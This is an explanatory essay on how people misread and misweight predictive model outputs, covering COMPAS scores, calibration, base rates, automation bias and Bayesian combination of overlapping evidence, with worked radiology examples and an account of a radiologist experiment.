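# How people misread model predictions, and what it does to decisions made with machines

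## What a prediction states and where readers go wrong

A predictive model is a procedure, now usually a computer program, that takes facts about a case and estimates something nobody yet knows for certain, such as whether a river will flood, a borrower will repay, or a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour. When much depends on the answer, a person usually reads the estimate and makes the decision. This is meant to let each correct the other's errors, but the two together can decide worse than either would alone, for example when the person misunderstands what the output means.

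Suppose a hospital uses a model to help decide which patients can go home. The model gives one patient an 8 out of 10, a rank meaning that the patient looks riskier than about 70% of past patients. Of past patients with an 8, only 12 in 100 came back to the hospital within a month, and the hospital's rule is to keep people in when that figure passes 25. The doctor had meant to discharge this patient, who lives with a daughter who is a nurse, but misreads the 8 as an 80% chance of relapse and keeps the patient in for another week. The patient catches an infection on the ward. The doctor would have sent the patient home without the model, and a clerk applying the hospital's rule to the model's output would have done the same.

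### The parts of a prediction

A prediction has a target, a reference group, a set of inputs and a form. The doctor saw only a number and had to guess the rest.

The prediction target is the exact event and time span to which the output refers. Often the event is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the reader cares about. COMPAS, a risk assessment that criminal justice agencies across the United States use, has scales for the risk that a person will offend again. Nobody can observe all offending, so the people who build and test such scales use a proxy. For ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, reporters took the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked how many faced new criminal charges over the next two years, the same benchmark that the creators of COMPAS had used. Charges miss some offenses and include some people who did not offend, so a judge who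 reads the score as a forecast of conduct misreads it. Records can also be incomplete. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), which covers a version for pretrial decisions, notes that the developers' data could miss felonies that unsupervised defendants committed outside Kent County, where the study took place.

A prediction can also leave out its time span. *Why do single event probabilities confuse patients?* (Gigerenzer and Galesic, 2012) quotes the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which once advertised condoms as "85-98% effective at preventing pregnancy". A reader could take the remaining 2% to 15% as the risk each time a couple has sex. Other sites explain that such figures refer to the share of women who have an unplanned pregnancy in their first year of using a method. If the risk were 2% each time, the chance of pregnancy over a hundred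 encounters would be about 87%.

The reference group is the set of cases a probability refers to. When a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, some listeners think it will rain for 30% of the day, and others think it will rain over 30% of the region. The forecaster means that it rains on 30% of the days that get this forecast. Gigerenzer and Galesic also describe a psychiatrist who told patients that an antidepressant carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that 30–50% of patients would have one, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. When he instead said "three to five" out of every ten patients, people became less anxious about the drug. A reader who wants to check a probability against what happens needs a group of cases to count, even though, as some philosophers argue, a probability for one person may make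 sense without a group, as a physical tendency or a degree of belief.

When a score is a rank, someone also has to choose the comparison group. COMPAS compares each person with a "norm group" of other offenders, and each agency selects its own. *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft report on Wisconsin's assessments, compared 17,593 assessments from one division of the state's corrections department and 3,546 from another with the general norm group that the state had used for both, to pick the best norm group for future use. If one norm group is riskier overall than another, the same person with the same answers will get a lower score when compared with the riskier group.

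The inputs are the facts that go into the model. Readers make two opposite mistakes about them. They may assume that the model uses everything in the file, so that nothing they know could change the prediction. Or they may adjust the prediction for a fact the model has already used, and so count it twice. Outsiders can seldom tell which inputs a model uses. For the pretrial version of COMPAS, for example, researchers used what the Stanford factsheet calls "subject matter knowledge" to pick 38 variables from the full assessment.

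The mistake in the hospital example comes from the form of the output. An output may be a probability, a rank, a category or a yes/no flag, and a numeral on a screen can be any of the first three. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, explained in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) that a person with a score of 4 looks less risky than 60% of the norm group and more risky than 30% of it. The score is therefore a rank, and the ranking could stay the same even if rearrests fell by half everywhere. DCJS, New York State's criminal justice agency, studied 16,303 probation cases and found that each of the ten scores held about a tenth of the people, as expected of a ranking.

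Risk categories can also be misread as probabilities. The COMPAS guide typically labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 moderate and 8 to 10 high, so "high" covers about three in ten of the norm group, whatever their actual chance of reoffending. Someone who reads "high risk" as "will probably reoffend" has assumed a probability that the label does not contain. The categories also exaggerate small differences, because two people who are nearly alike but score 7 and 8 get different labels.

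A flag combines an estimate with a decision about when to act. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, a 2026 review of tools for diagnosing appendicitis in children, treats the accuracy of a probability separately from the choice of the cut point for action. Someone who sets a low cut point to miss few cases accepts many false alarms. A doctor who treats the flag as a finding, like a positive biopsy, overlooks that choice. The absence of a flag can also mislead. In Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, guidance for National Health Service staff, people interviewed about AI in clinical work warned that staff under pressure might come to treat an unflagged scan as safe. If a tool only moves urgent scans up the queue, the absence of a flag does not mean that anyone has cleared the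 scan.

Image classifiers and language models often attach a confidence figure, say 94%, to an answer. Readers may mistake this for the model's overall accuracy, the share of all its answers that are right. But a model that is right in 80% of cases can attach 94% to one answer and 55% to the next. Readers may also make the reverse error and take an advertised accuracy of 94% as the chance that a particular answer is right, although hard cases may account for most of the mistakes. Even the confidence figure can be taken literally only if the model's past figures have matched how often its answers were right.

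### Calibration and discrimination

If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the cases it gives a 70% probability turn out positive. Discrimination is a separate property, the ability to rank positive cases above negative ones. It is usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"). *Application of clinical prediction modeling in pediatric neurosurgery* explains the AUC by comparing two randomly selected children, one with the outcome and one without. The AUC is the probability that the model gives the higher score to the child with the outcome. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1.0 means it is perfect.

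A model can rank cases well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives the example of a model that assigns a high-risk patient a 7% chance of the event and a low-risk patient 1%, when the real figures are 70% and 10%. The model gets the order and even the seven-to-one ratio right, but a patient told "7%" would be badly misinformed. Now suppose a disease affects 2% of the patients at a clinic, and a model gives every patient a 2% risk. The model is perfectly calibrated, because 2% of the patients given that figure are ill, but its AUC is 0.5, so it is useless for deciding whom to examine first.

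The difference matters in practice because developers tend to report discrimination, while readers tend to need calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, which other researchers had tested on two million patients. Their AUCs were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A doctor who chose the model with the higher AUC would therefore have treated nearly twice as many men, including many whose actual risk was below 20%.

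Calibration also tends to worsen when a model is used in a new place or a later year. A model developed where a disease is common may overestimate risk where the disease is rarer. Patients, treatments and referral habits also change over time. An overly complex model fits chance patterns in its development data, and then gives figures that are too high for high-risk people and too low for low-risk people. Readers can't always guess the direction of the error. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease developed with data from 18 European and American centres, where 31% of patients had the disease. In Innsbruck, the model's figures were too high on the whole, and too extreme, even though 44% of patients there had the disease, which might have led one to expect figures that were too low.

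People can rarely tell from personal experience whether a model is calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise assessment, far more than one doctor is likely to remember.

### Base rates and the meaning of an alarm

The base rate is how common the predicted event is in the relevant group, before anyone knows anything about an individual case. Ignoring it is perhaps the best-known error in reading a flag.

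If 20 of 1,000 patients are ill, an alarm that catches 90% of the ill and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy will flag 18 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones. Of the 116 flagged patients, about 15.5% are ill. Someone who hears that the alarm "catches 90%" and concludes that a flagged patient has a 90% chance of being ill has confused the share of ill patients who are flagged with the share of flagged patients who are ill.

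The second answer depends heavily on the base rate, even when the alarm itself stays the same:

| Ill, out of 1,000 | Ill and flagged | Healthy and flagged | Chance that a flagged patient is ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

So the naive reading of this alarm is correct only where half the patients are ill. A specialist who learned to trust the alarm on a ward of very sick people would greatly overestimate how likely a flagged patient is to be ill in general screening.

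Dismissing the alarm because most of its flags are false would be just as wrong. A flag raises the chance of illness from 2% to 15.5%, nearly eightfold, which may well justify a second test. Without a flag, the chance drops to 2 in 884, or about 0.2%. Yet staff who get 98 false alarms for every 18 true ones may stop responding, which Health Education England calls alert fatigue. If they ignore every flag, they will miss the 18 ill patients the alarm caught.

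Accuracy doesn't help here. The alarm correctly classifies 18 ill patients and 882 healthy ones out of 1,000, so it is 90% accurate. A machine that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate but would miss every ill patient.

### Too much weight or too little

Readers can make errors even when they understand what a prediction states. A doctor may know that a score of 8 is a rank and still give it too much weight. When judgement departs systematically from a stated norm, the error is called a cognitive bias. The norm in this field is usually Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence.

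*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as giving a machine's output too much weight relative to one's own information, and automation neglect as giving it too little. Health Education England defines automation bias more loosely, as a tendency to accept a recommendation uncritically. Under the first, stricter definition, one can't show bias without knowing how good each source of information is. A doctor who agrees with a model in 95 cases out of 100 may look uncritical, but that may be the right amount of agreement if the model is very good and the doctor has little to add.

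Agarwal and colleagues add a third error, signal dependence neglect, which is treating the model's output and one's own judgement as separate evidence when they rest partly on the same facts. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and suspects pneumonia, and a classifier that uses the same image also gives pneumonia a high probability. The radiologist feels doubly sure, although the diagnosis and the prediction may both be based on one misleading shadow. A person can make this error alongside automation neglect, giving a model too little weight in general but still becoming too confident when its output matches their own judgement.

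Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use a model despite good evidence that it works well. It can cause automation neglect, but people can also underweight a model they like because they do not know how good it is. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who spent decades comparing experts with formulas, listed reasons for the reluctance in 1986, and Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces them. Meehl put sheer ignorance first, complaining that most of the University of Minnesota's doctoral trainees in clinical psychology did not know what Bayes' theorem was. Other reasons concerned livelihood, self-image and the feeling that an equation treats a person as an object.

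*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) separates biases that distort a person's view of the facts from those that distort the response to the model's output. It places confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, in the first group. Anchoring, in which the person starts from the output and adjusts too little, belongs to the second. The point at which someone sees the output therefore matters. A doctor who sees the score before examining the patient risks anchoring, while one who has already reached a firm view may accept the score if it agrees and dismiss it if it does not.

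Bias and misreading can lead to the same behavior. A doctor who ignores a prediction of 8 may distrust machines, or may think the 8 means 8%. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the errors they study come from faulty reasoning or from sound reasoning with a wrong idea of what the AI's predictions mean. The distinction matters for fixing the problem, because a clearer label on the screen would help a doctor who misreads the number but do little for one who distrusts machines.

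### Local knowledge and the broken leg

The doctor in the hospital example knew about the daughter. Such local knowledge, meaning what a person knows about the case or place that is missing from the model, is the main argument for keeping a person in the decision. The argument goes back at least to the 1940s, when the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to inferring one person's chances from a group's rate. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, he argued, it does not follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, because each person has a particular history that the group average leaves out.

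Meehl's 1954 book took the objection seriously and gave the field its standard illustration. A formula predicts very successfully whether a certain person will go to the cinema each week. Anyone sensible who learned that this person was in a cast with a broken leg would drop the formula's prediction for that week. Even a well-made formula can miss this, because broken legs are so rare that its data may contain none, and a developer cannot estimate the effect of something that never appears in the data.

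The broken leg is such a good reason to override because the fact is certain, the formula has not used it, and its effect on the target is large and obvious. Most local knowledge is weaker on at least one of these counts. In the daughter's case, the model may already have "lives with family" among its inputs, and the doctor would then be counting part of the same fact twice. The target was return to hospital within a month. A nurse at home might prevent a relapse, but she might also spot early symptoms and bring the patient back sooner, which would make a return within the month more likely. Without knowing the target, the doctor cannot tell whether the daughter should raise or lower the estimate.

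The early studies that Meehl collected suggest that people see exceptions to a formula too often. In one, counselors at the University of Minnesota predicted the grades of 162 new students using test scores, questionnaires, an interviewer's notes and an interview of their own. A clerk put only school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. The counselors did no better than the clerk. In a later preface to the book, Meehl cited a review of 136 studies in which experts' informal judgement beat the statistical method in no more than 5%. Most of that evidence concerns experts who worked in place of a formula rather than with one.

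A study by Melton, also among Meehl's cases, comes closer. Fourteen counselors predicted the first-year grades of 543 students after interviews of 45 minutes to an hour, with more data than the formula used. Eleven were less accurate than the formula, and the other three beat it by margins too small to rule out luck. Even when the counselors knew the formula's predictions, they tended to do worse than the formula alone, though this result was only borderline significant statistically. With the formula's table, the weaker counselors predicted as well as the good ones.

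## How a person should combine a prediction with local knowledge

Bayes' rule shows how Melton's counselors should have combined the formula's prediction with what they learned in their interviews. The rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or one case with the event for every nine without it. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is true than if it is false. Researchers often take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into an addition:

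log-odds after = log-odds before + log of the likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 raises the estimate, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it where it was.

### Evidence that overlaps

Suppose 10% of the patients who come for a chest X-ray have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. This raises the odds of pneumonia from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 30.8%. A model then gives a high output for the same X-ray, and such an output is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If the radiologist multiplies the odds by six, they become 24:9, a probability of 72.7%.

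The right answer is 40%. A count of 1,000 such patients shows why:

| | Shadow and high output | Shadow only | High output only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 24 | 16 | 36 | 24 | 100 |
| No pneumonia | 36 | 54 | 54 | 756 | 900 |

Of the 60 patients with both signs, 24 have pneumonia. The radiologist who multiplied by 4 and then by 6 assumed that the two signs were independent among healthy patients. A tenth of the 900 healthy patients have the shadow and a tenth get the high output from the model, so if the signs were independent, only 9 would have both. In fact 36 do, because something that casts a shadow on a healthy chest, such as an old scar, often raises the model's output too.

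The correct ratio compares only patients who have the shadow. Among them, the model's output is high for 24 of the 40 with pneumonia (60%) and 36 of the 90 without it (40%), a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the odds of pneumonia, 4 to 9, by 1.5 gives 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%.

The radiologist can also start from the model's output. Of the 150 patients with a high output, 60 have pneumonia, so a high output alone means a 40% chance of pneumonia. Among these patients, 40% have pneumonia whether or not the radiologist sees a shadow, so the shadow adds no information. The output already reflects what the radiologist saw, and the radiologist should use the 40% figure unchanged.

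It is often easier to start from the model's prediction and adjust it for local knowledge. In the hospital example, the doctor can start from the 12% return rate for a score of 8 and ask whether having a nurse at home is more or less common among patients with that score who came back than among those who did not. If it is half as common, a ratio of 0.5, the estimate falls from 12% to 6.4%. If the model already counts "lives with family", the ratio will probably be closer to 1. For Meehl's broken leg, the ratio is extreme whatever the formula predicts. If a cast is a hundred times rarer in weeks with a cinema visit than in weeks without one, a 90% prediction drops to about 8%.

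Multiplying is correct when the evidence is separate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a model each catch 70% of the ill and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy, using different evidence. A flag from either one means only a 6.5% chance of disease, but flags from both mean 83.1%. A cautious doctor who averaged the two figures would stay at 6.5% and might never treat. A person who does not know how much the evidence overlaps cannot tell whether their case is like this one or like the shadow, where multiplying fails.

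### Weights on the two sources

To describe how people depart from Bayes' rule, Agarwal and colleagues use a formula that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

log-odds after = b × log of the model's likelihood ratio + d × the person's own log-odds

The person's own log-odds contain the base rate and whatever the person has observed. The weight b applies to the model's evidence, and d applies to the person's own estimate. Someone who follows Bayes' rule has b = d = 1 and uses the likelihood ratio that holds given what they already know, which is 1.5 in the pneumonia example. Automation neglect means that b is smaller than d, and automation bias means that b is larger than d. If both weights are 0.5, the person shows neither error, but their final estimate is closer to 50% than Bayes' rule would put it. Signal dependence neglect means using the ratio for the model's output taken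 alone, which is 6 in the example, instead of 1.5.

When Agarwal and colleagues fitted the formula to the judgements of professional radiologists, the version that matched best had b = 0.26, d = 0.88 and the ratio taken alone. These are the results for the patient with the shadow:

| How the radiologist combines the evidence | Ratio used | b | d | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the model | none | 0 | 1 | 30.8% |
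| Correctly | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 40.0% |
| Underweights the model | 1.5 | 0.26 | 1 | 33.1% |
| Double counts | 6 | 1 | 1 | 72.7% |
| Double counts and underweights | 6 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 43.8% |

A radiologist who makes both errors ends up less than four points from the right answer, because in this case the errors happen to nearly cancel. With a weight of 0.26, a ratio of 6 has the same effect as a ratio of about 1.6, which is close to the correct 1.5.

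Automation neglect alone never makes a model's help harmful on average, as Agarwal and colleagues prove for the case where d is exactly 1. The radiologist who only underweights the model raises their estimate from 30.8% to 33.1%, which is in the right direction but not far enough. If treatment starts at 32%, this radiologist decides to treat, as would someone who reasoned perfectly. If treatment starts at 35%, the radiologist makes the same decision as they would have without the model, and so misses its benefit. Underweighting the model can't move the estimate across a cut-off that the full adjustment would not also cross. Because the result is about averages, a sound decision can still turn out badly for one patient.

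Automation bias can do harm because the radiologist may adjust their estimate too far in response to the prediction. If they give the correct ratio a weight of 2, their estimate reaches 50%. If treatment starts at 45%, they now treat a patient whom they would rightly have left untreated without the model. Double counting can also lead to wrong treatment, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that it can worsen decisions whatever the weights, as long as both are above zero. In the example, even the radiologist at 43.8% would wrongly treat the patient if the cut-off were 42%.

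The reassuring result about neglect also depends on d being 1. Agarwal and colleagues call their estimate close to 1, but it was 0.88 with a standard error of only 0.01, and any weight below 1 pulls a person's own estimate toward 50%. Suppose the threshold for treatment is 20% and the radiologist's own estimate is 19%. The model's output is weak evidence against treatment, with a correct ratio of 0.9, and should lower the estimate to 17.4%. With b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, the radiologist instead arrives at 21.4% and treats the patient. This error can happen only near a cut-off, so it is probably a smaller problem than double counting.

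Researchers can build double counting into their own standard of good reasoning. Rastogi and colleagues describe a rational user of AI who treats the facts of the case and the AI's output as independent evidence. By Agarwal and colleagues' standard, that user makes a mistake whenever the two overlap. Rastogi and colleagues' formula does have the advantage of weighting the person's starting belief and the facts of the case separately, whereas the single weight d covers both. Their formula can therefore represent confirmation bias as too much weight on the starting belief.

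### Moving in the wrong direction

Overlap can even reverse whether an output should raise or lower a person's estimate. With the same base rate of 10%, suppose a radiologist's own estimate is 70% and the model gives 30%. The model's figure is high compared with the average patient's risk, and it raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, a likelihood ratio of 3.86. A radiologist who multiplies their own odds of 7:3 by this ratio gets 9:1, or 90%, which is higher than either estimate.

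But the radiologist's patient isn't average. Suppose 100 patients have X-rays that look as bad as this one, and 70 of them have pneumonia. The model usually gives such patients a figure above 30% when they are ill, so it gives about 30% to only 14 of the 70, and to 12 of the other 30. That is 20% of the ill and 40% of the healthy, a ratio of 0.5. Of the 26 patients with this output, 14 have pneumonia, so the radiologist should have lowered the estimate to 53.8%.

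Underweighting the model does not fix this. With b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, the radiologist who uses the ratio of 3.86 arrives at 75%. The error is smaller than at 90%, but the estimate still rises when it should fall.

The ratio of 0.5 comes from the overlap, and a person can't work it out from the 70% and 30% alone. If the model had used blood tests that were independent of the X-ray, the correct estimate would have been 90%. As a rough guide, a person can ask what figure the model usually gives to cases that look like this one. An output well above that figure is a reason to raise their own estimate, and an output well below it is a reason to lower their estimate, even if the output is above the base rate.

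Such reversals may be common. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of their radiologists' assessments, the model's evidence pointed one way when taken alone and the opposite way given what the radiologist knew. In another 52.4%, the evidence taken alone pointed the right way but was too strong, so a radiologist who took it at face value could adjust too far. These estimates assume that the probabilities the radiologists reported without the model capture everything their evidence had in common with the model's, which is hard to check.

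The possibility of reversal also makes it harder for an observer to tell a bias from a correct response. Rastogi and colleagues include the weak evidence effect in their formula. In this effect, people who receive weak support for a conclusion move toward the opposite one. A radiologist who drops from 70% to 54% after an output of 30% seems to show this effect, since the output taken alone supports pneumonia, but the drop is correct in this example.

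### What assistance is worth

A person with a model can gain from new information and lose by misusing it. Amin and colleagues prove that the effect on the person's average error is the difference between the two:

gain from assistance = marginal value of the model's information − penalty for misuse

The marginal value is how much the error would fall if the person combined the output perfectly with what they already know. The penalty is how far the person's actual estimates are from the best possible ones. The equation holds for a family of error measures that includes squared error, the square of the gap between an estimate and the truth.

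For the 60 patients with both the shadow and the high output, the best estimate is 40%. Moving from 30.8% to 40% reduces squared error by 0.0085. Compared with an estimate of 40%, the radiologist who double counts and reaches 72.7% adds 0.107 to the squared error, more than twelve times that reduction, and would have done better without the model. The radiologist who estimates 43.8% adds only 0.0015 and keeps most of the gain.

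The equation uses as its baseline a person who makes the best possible use of their own evidence without the model, which few people do. A trainee who misreads shadows could also gain from the model correcting those mistakes, but the equation leaves out that benefit.

A model's marginal value can differ greatly from its value alone. Amin and colleagues show that the ratio of the two can take any value from zero upward. For the rare disease, neither flag alone might justify treatment, so each is worth almost nothing by itself but a great deal when combined with the other. An excellent model that uses the same X-ray features as an expert may add almost nothing to what the expert knows. A hospital therefore can't tell from a high benchmark score how much the model would help its own radiologists.

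### Overlap and improving models

Amin and colleagues study what happens as models get better by imagining a pool of equally informative cues about an unknown quantity. The person sees some of the cues, and the model sees others. The overlap coefficient is the share of the model's cues that the person already has. If a model uses ten cues and the person knows six of them, the coefficient is 0.6. The person knows how reliable each source is but treats the two as independent, and so counts the shared cues twice.

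The results depend on each source's precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. Precision rises with the number of cues. In the table below, the person's own cues and the general knowledge that anyone would start from each have a precision of 1. The overlap values are the ones Amin and colleagues plot, and the switching points come from their formulas.

| Overlap | Who does best as the model's precision rises from zero |
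|---|---|
| Low (0.45) | Person with model up to 1.55, then model alone |
| Intermediate (0.67) | Person alone up to 0.68, person with model up to 1.10, then model alone |
| High (0.85) | Person alone up to 1, then model alone |

When the person already knows less than half of the model's cues, even a weak model helps, because it brings more new information than repeated information. When the person knows more than half, a weak model does harm, and only a stronger one brings enough new information to make up for counting the familiar cues twice. With these numbers, once the overlap is above 0.75, the person with the model does not beat both the person alone and the model alone at any level of precision.

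In all three rows the model alone eventually does best, and Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable as models improve. That result follows from the person's error. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the model alone, since they could always copy its answer, and any local knowledge would let them do better. The claim of inevitability therefore assumes that people never learn to allow for overlap. Amin and colleagues say that training or better displays could delay the point at which the model alone does best.

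It also assumes that models can become precise enough. A model's precision stops rising once it has used every cue available to it. With an overlap of 0.45, the model has to reach a precision of 1.55 to do better than the person with the model. If the available records and images only allow a precision of 1.2, the model will never do better. Local knowledge, such as what a nurse notices at the bedside and nobody writes down, is often missing from these sources.

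Amin and colleagues treat overlap as a fixed feature of a field. They show that overlap stays about the same if a better model draws more cues at random from the same pool, because the proportions of familiar and unfamiliar cues stay steady. A new sensor or a shift in what people attend to would change the overlap. Developers could also lower it deliberately by training models to predict what people miss, as Amin and colleagues recommend. The exact switching points also depend on the assumptions that cues are normally distributed and that loss is measured by squared error.

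The cut-off of one half also depends heavily on the assumption that the person gives the model's output its full weight (b = 1), whereas the radiologists' estimated weight was 0.26. Amin and colleagues don't work out the case of a lower weight, but if the person multiplies the model's precision by b, a weak model does harm only when overlap exceeds 1 − b/2. That gives their cut-off of 0.5 for b = 1, and 0.87 for b = 0.26. In this set-up, people who distrust a model are fairly well protected against counting its evidence twice, though they also gain less when its information is new.

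### Bias or a wrong picture of the model

Bayes' rule specifies how to use a likelihood ratio, but not which ratio to believe. A radiologist who knows that the output has a ratio of 6 but gives it a weight of 0.26 will report the same probability as one who wrongly believes that the ratio is 1.6 and applies Bayes' rule perfectly. Only the first has a cognitive bias in the strict sense, because the second reasons soundly from a wrong belief about the model. Agarwal and colleagues use "automation neglect" to cover both.

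One kind of wrong picture is doubt about the source. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes a person who follows Bayes' rule but considers more than one explanation of how a message was produced, and who reconsiders those explanations when the message is rare. A radiologist who reasoned this way might see a surprisingly high output, conclude that something was wrong with the model, and barely change their view of the patient.

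People can also misjudge their own accuracy. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalyzed data on the same 227 radiologists. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy improved more with the model's help. This correlation doesn't show that better self-knowledge would cause a larger gain, but it fits the formula, in which a person who overrates their own evidence starts from the wrong log-odds.

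Giving evidence less than its full weight may even be sensible. *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* (2024) points out that a behavioral economist would call it an error to put full weight on the prior and reduced weight on the evidence, while some statisticians recommend this as protection against a wrong model of the data. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, prove that when people learn with a wrong model, departing from Bayes' rule can lead to better results than following it. In the example of the radiologist with the shadow, someone who doesn't know how far the model's evidence overlaps with their own does much better by discounting a ratio of 6 than by using it in full. Discounting helps little when the ratio points the wrong way, as it did for the patient at 70%.

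An obvious way to separate the two explanations is to give people better information and see whether they change. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) did this with 377 US residents in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, where DGP stands for data-generating process, the way a message comes about. Participants looked at photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. About half learned that the AI was right 76% of the time overall, and for about 83% of the people over 21 and 70% of those under 21.

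The two groups revised their estimates in almost the same way. This is only weak evidence against the idea that information is all people lack. The rates covered all faces, but participants needed to know how often the AI gave each recommendation for faces like the one on the screen. The information also changed beliefs about the AI only slightly. Participants who received it rated the accuracy of "Over 21" recommendations 5.8 percentage points higher than the others, and the two groups' ratings of overall accuracy hardly differed.

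The same experiment raises doubts about the formula with b and d, because one pair of weights can't describe people who underreact in the middle of the scale and overreact at its ends. Fitted to all the data, the formula gives b = 0.51 and d = 0.78, which would mean automation neglect. Yet when the AI disagreed with participants who were nearly sure that a person was under 21, they raised their estimate that the person was 21 or older from 2.5% to 31.8% on average. For a single participant, that change would require a likelihood ratio of about 18, but the recommendation alone had a ratio of 2.75.

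A simpler rule fitted the average behavior better. Under this rule, people keep their estimate if the recommendation is on the same side of 50%, and otherwise move it part of the way to 50%. But participants differed, and the formula with b and d still described about a third of them better than a more flexible version of this rule. The formula may suit some tasks better than others. Agarwal and colleagues found that it came close to a version with fewer restrictions for radiologists, who saw probabilities rather than a two-way recommendation.

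Comparing people's estimates before and after a recommendation will rarely settle whether they follow Bayes' rule. Kovach and colleagues show that almost any single revision is consistent with the rule if one may assume anything about how the AI responds to a particular face. The exception is a person who starts at exactly 0% or 100%, because no evidence should change that estimate. Some of these people may be rounding, though, and report 0% when they mean "very unlikely".

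A better test is to ask people in advance what they would conclude from each possible output. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 30% chance of pneumonia, and plans to raise that to 60% if the model flags the patient and keep it at 30% if it doesn't. No belief about the model can justify this plan, because if a flag is evidence for pneumonia, the absence of a flag must be evidence against it and should lower the estimate. Kovach and colleagues' participants may have reasoned this way, since they mostly kept their judgments when the AI agreed with them and changed them when it disagreed. But each participant saw only one recommendation for each face, so nobody knows how they would have responded to the other.

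Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, generalize this kind of test. They take a person's rule for revising beliefs and the person's forecast of what they will later believe, and derive the conditions under which the two are consistent with using Bayes' rule with a mistaken view of the evidence. They show that when these conditions hold, the rule and the forecast together identify exactly one such view. A researcher could then see what a radiologist believes about the model and correct that belief. If the conditions fail, no mistaken view of this kind explains the behavior.

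A radiologist who misunderstands the model needs to learn which inputs it uses and what it usually outputs for patients like the one at hand. If a radiologist understands the model but still can't combine the evidence correctly, software could merge the radiologist's estimate with the model's, or the hospital could assign each case to either the radiologist or the model.

Correcting only one of the two errors can make the estimate worse. For the patient with the shadow, the radiologist who double counts and underweights the model arrives at 43.8%, instead of the correct 40%. If training persuades this radiologist to give the model full weight but doesn't correct the double counting, the estimate rises to about 75%. If training corrects the double counting but leaves the weights as they are, the estimate falls to 35.2%, which is also slightly further from the correct answer.

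## Experiments in which the person knows something the model does not

To find out how people combine a prediction with local knowledge, researchers need to control whether a person sees the model's output and whether they see facts the model lacks. Agarwal and colleagues did this with 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 past patients from Stanford University's health system. Their weights of b = 0.26 and d = 0.88 come from this experiment. The data are public, and others have reanalyzed them.

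### X-rays with and without the model

The radiologists always saw a patient's chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the model's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The model, CheXpert, is a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. Its only input is the image, so the history is local knowledge in the strict sense. The history can help a radiologist interpret a white patch on an X-ray, which may be fluid, pus or blood. If the notes mention a persistent cough, pneumonia is a likely cause, and if there is no cough, cancer becomes more likely.

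For each possible finding, the radiologists rated its probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings, airspace opacity (patches in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the area around it.

Agarwal and colleagues divided the radiologists among three designs:

| Design | Radiologists | Patients per radiologist | Same patient with and without the model? |
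|---|---|---|---|
| Separate patients | 159 | 60, with 15 in each condition | No |
| Repeated patients | 33 | 60, each in all four conditions | Yes, at least two weeks apart |
| Second look | 35 | 50, first without the model and then with it | Yes, with the model always second |

The separate-patients design is enough to show whether the model helps on average. But the formula with b and d describes how one radiologist's estimate for one patient changes, so using it requires that radiologist's estimate for that patient both with and without the model. Comparing two radiologists would not work, because they differ in skill.

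A radiologist who reads the same patient twice may also remember the model's earlier prediction. The two-week gap seems to have prevented this. Radiologists moved toward the model's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. The second-look design avoids the problem because radiologists read all 50 patients without predictions before they see any. But a second reading might be better than the first for reasons unrelated to the model. In the other two designs, practice made radiologists faster but no more accurate, which suggests this effect is small.

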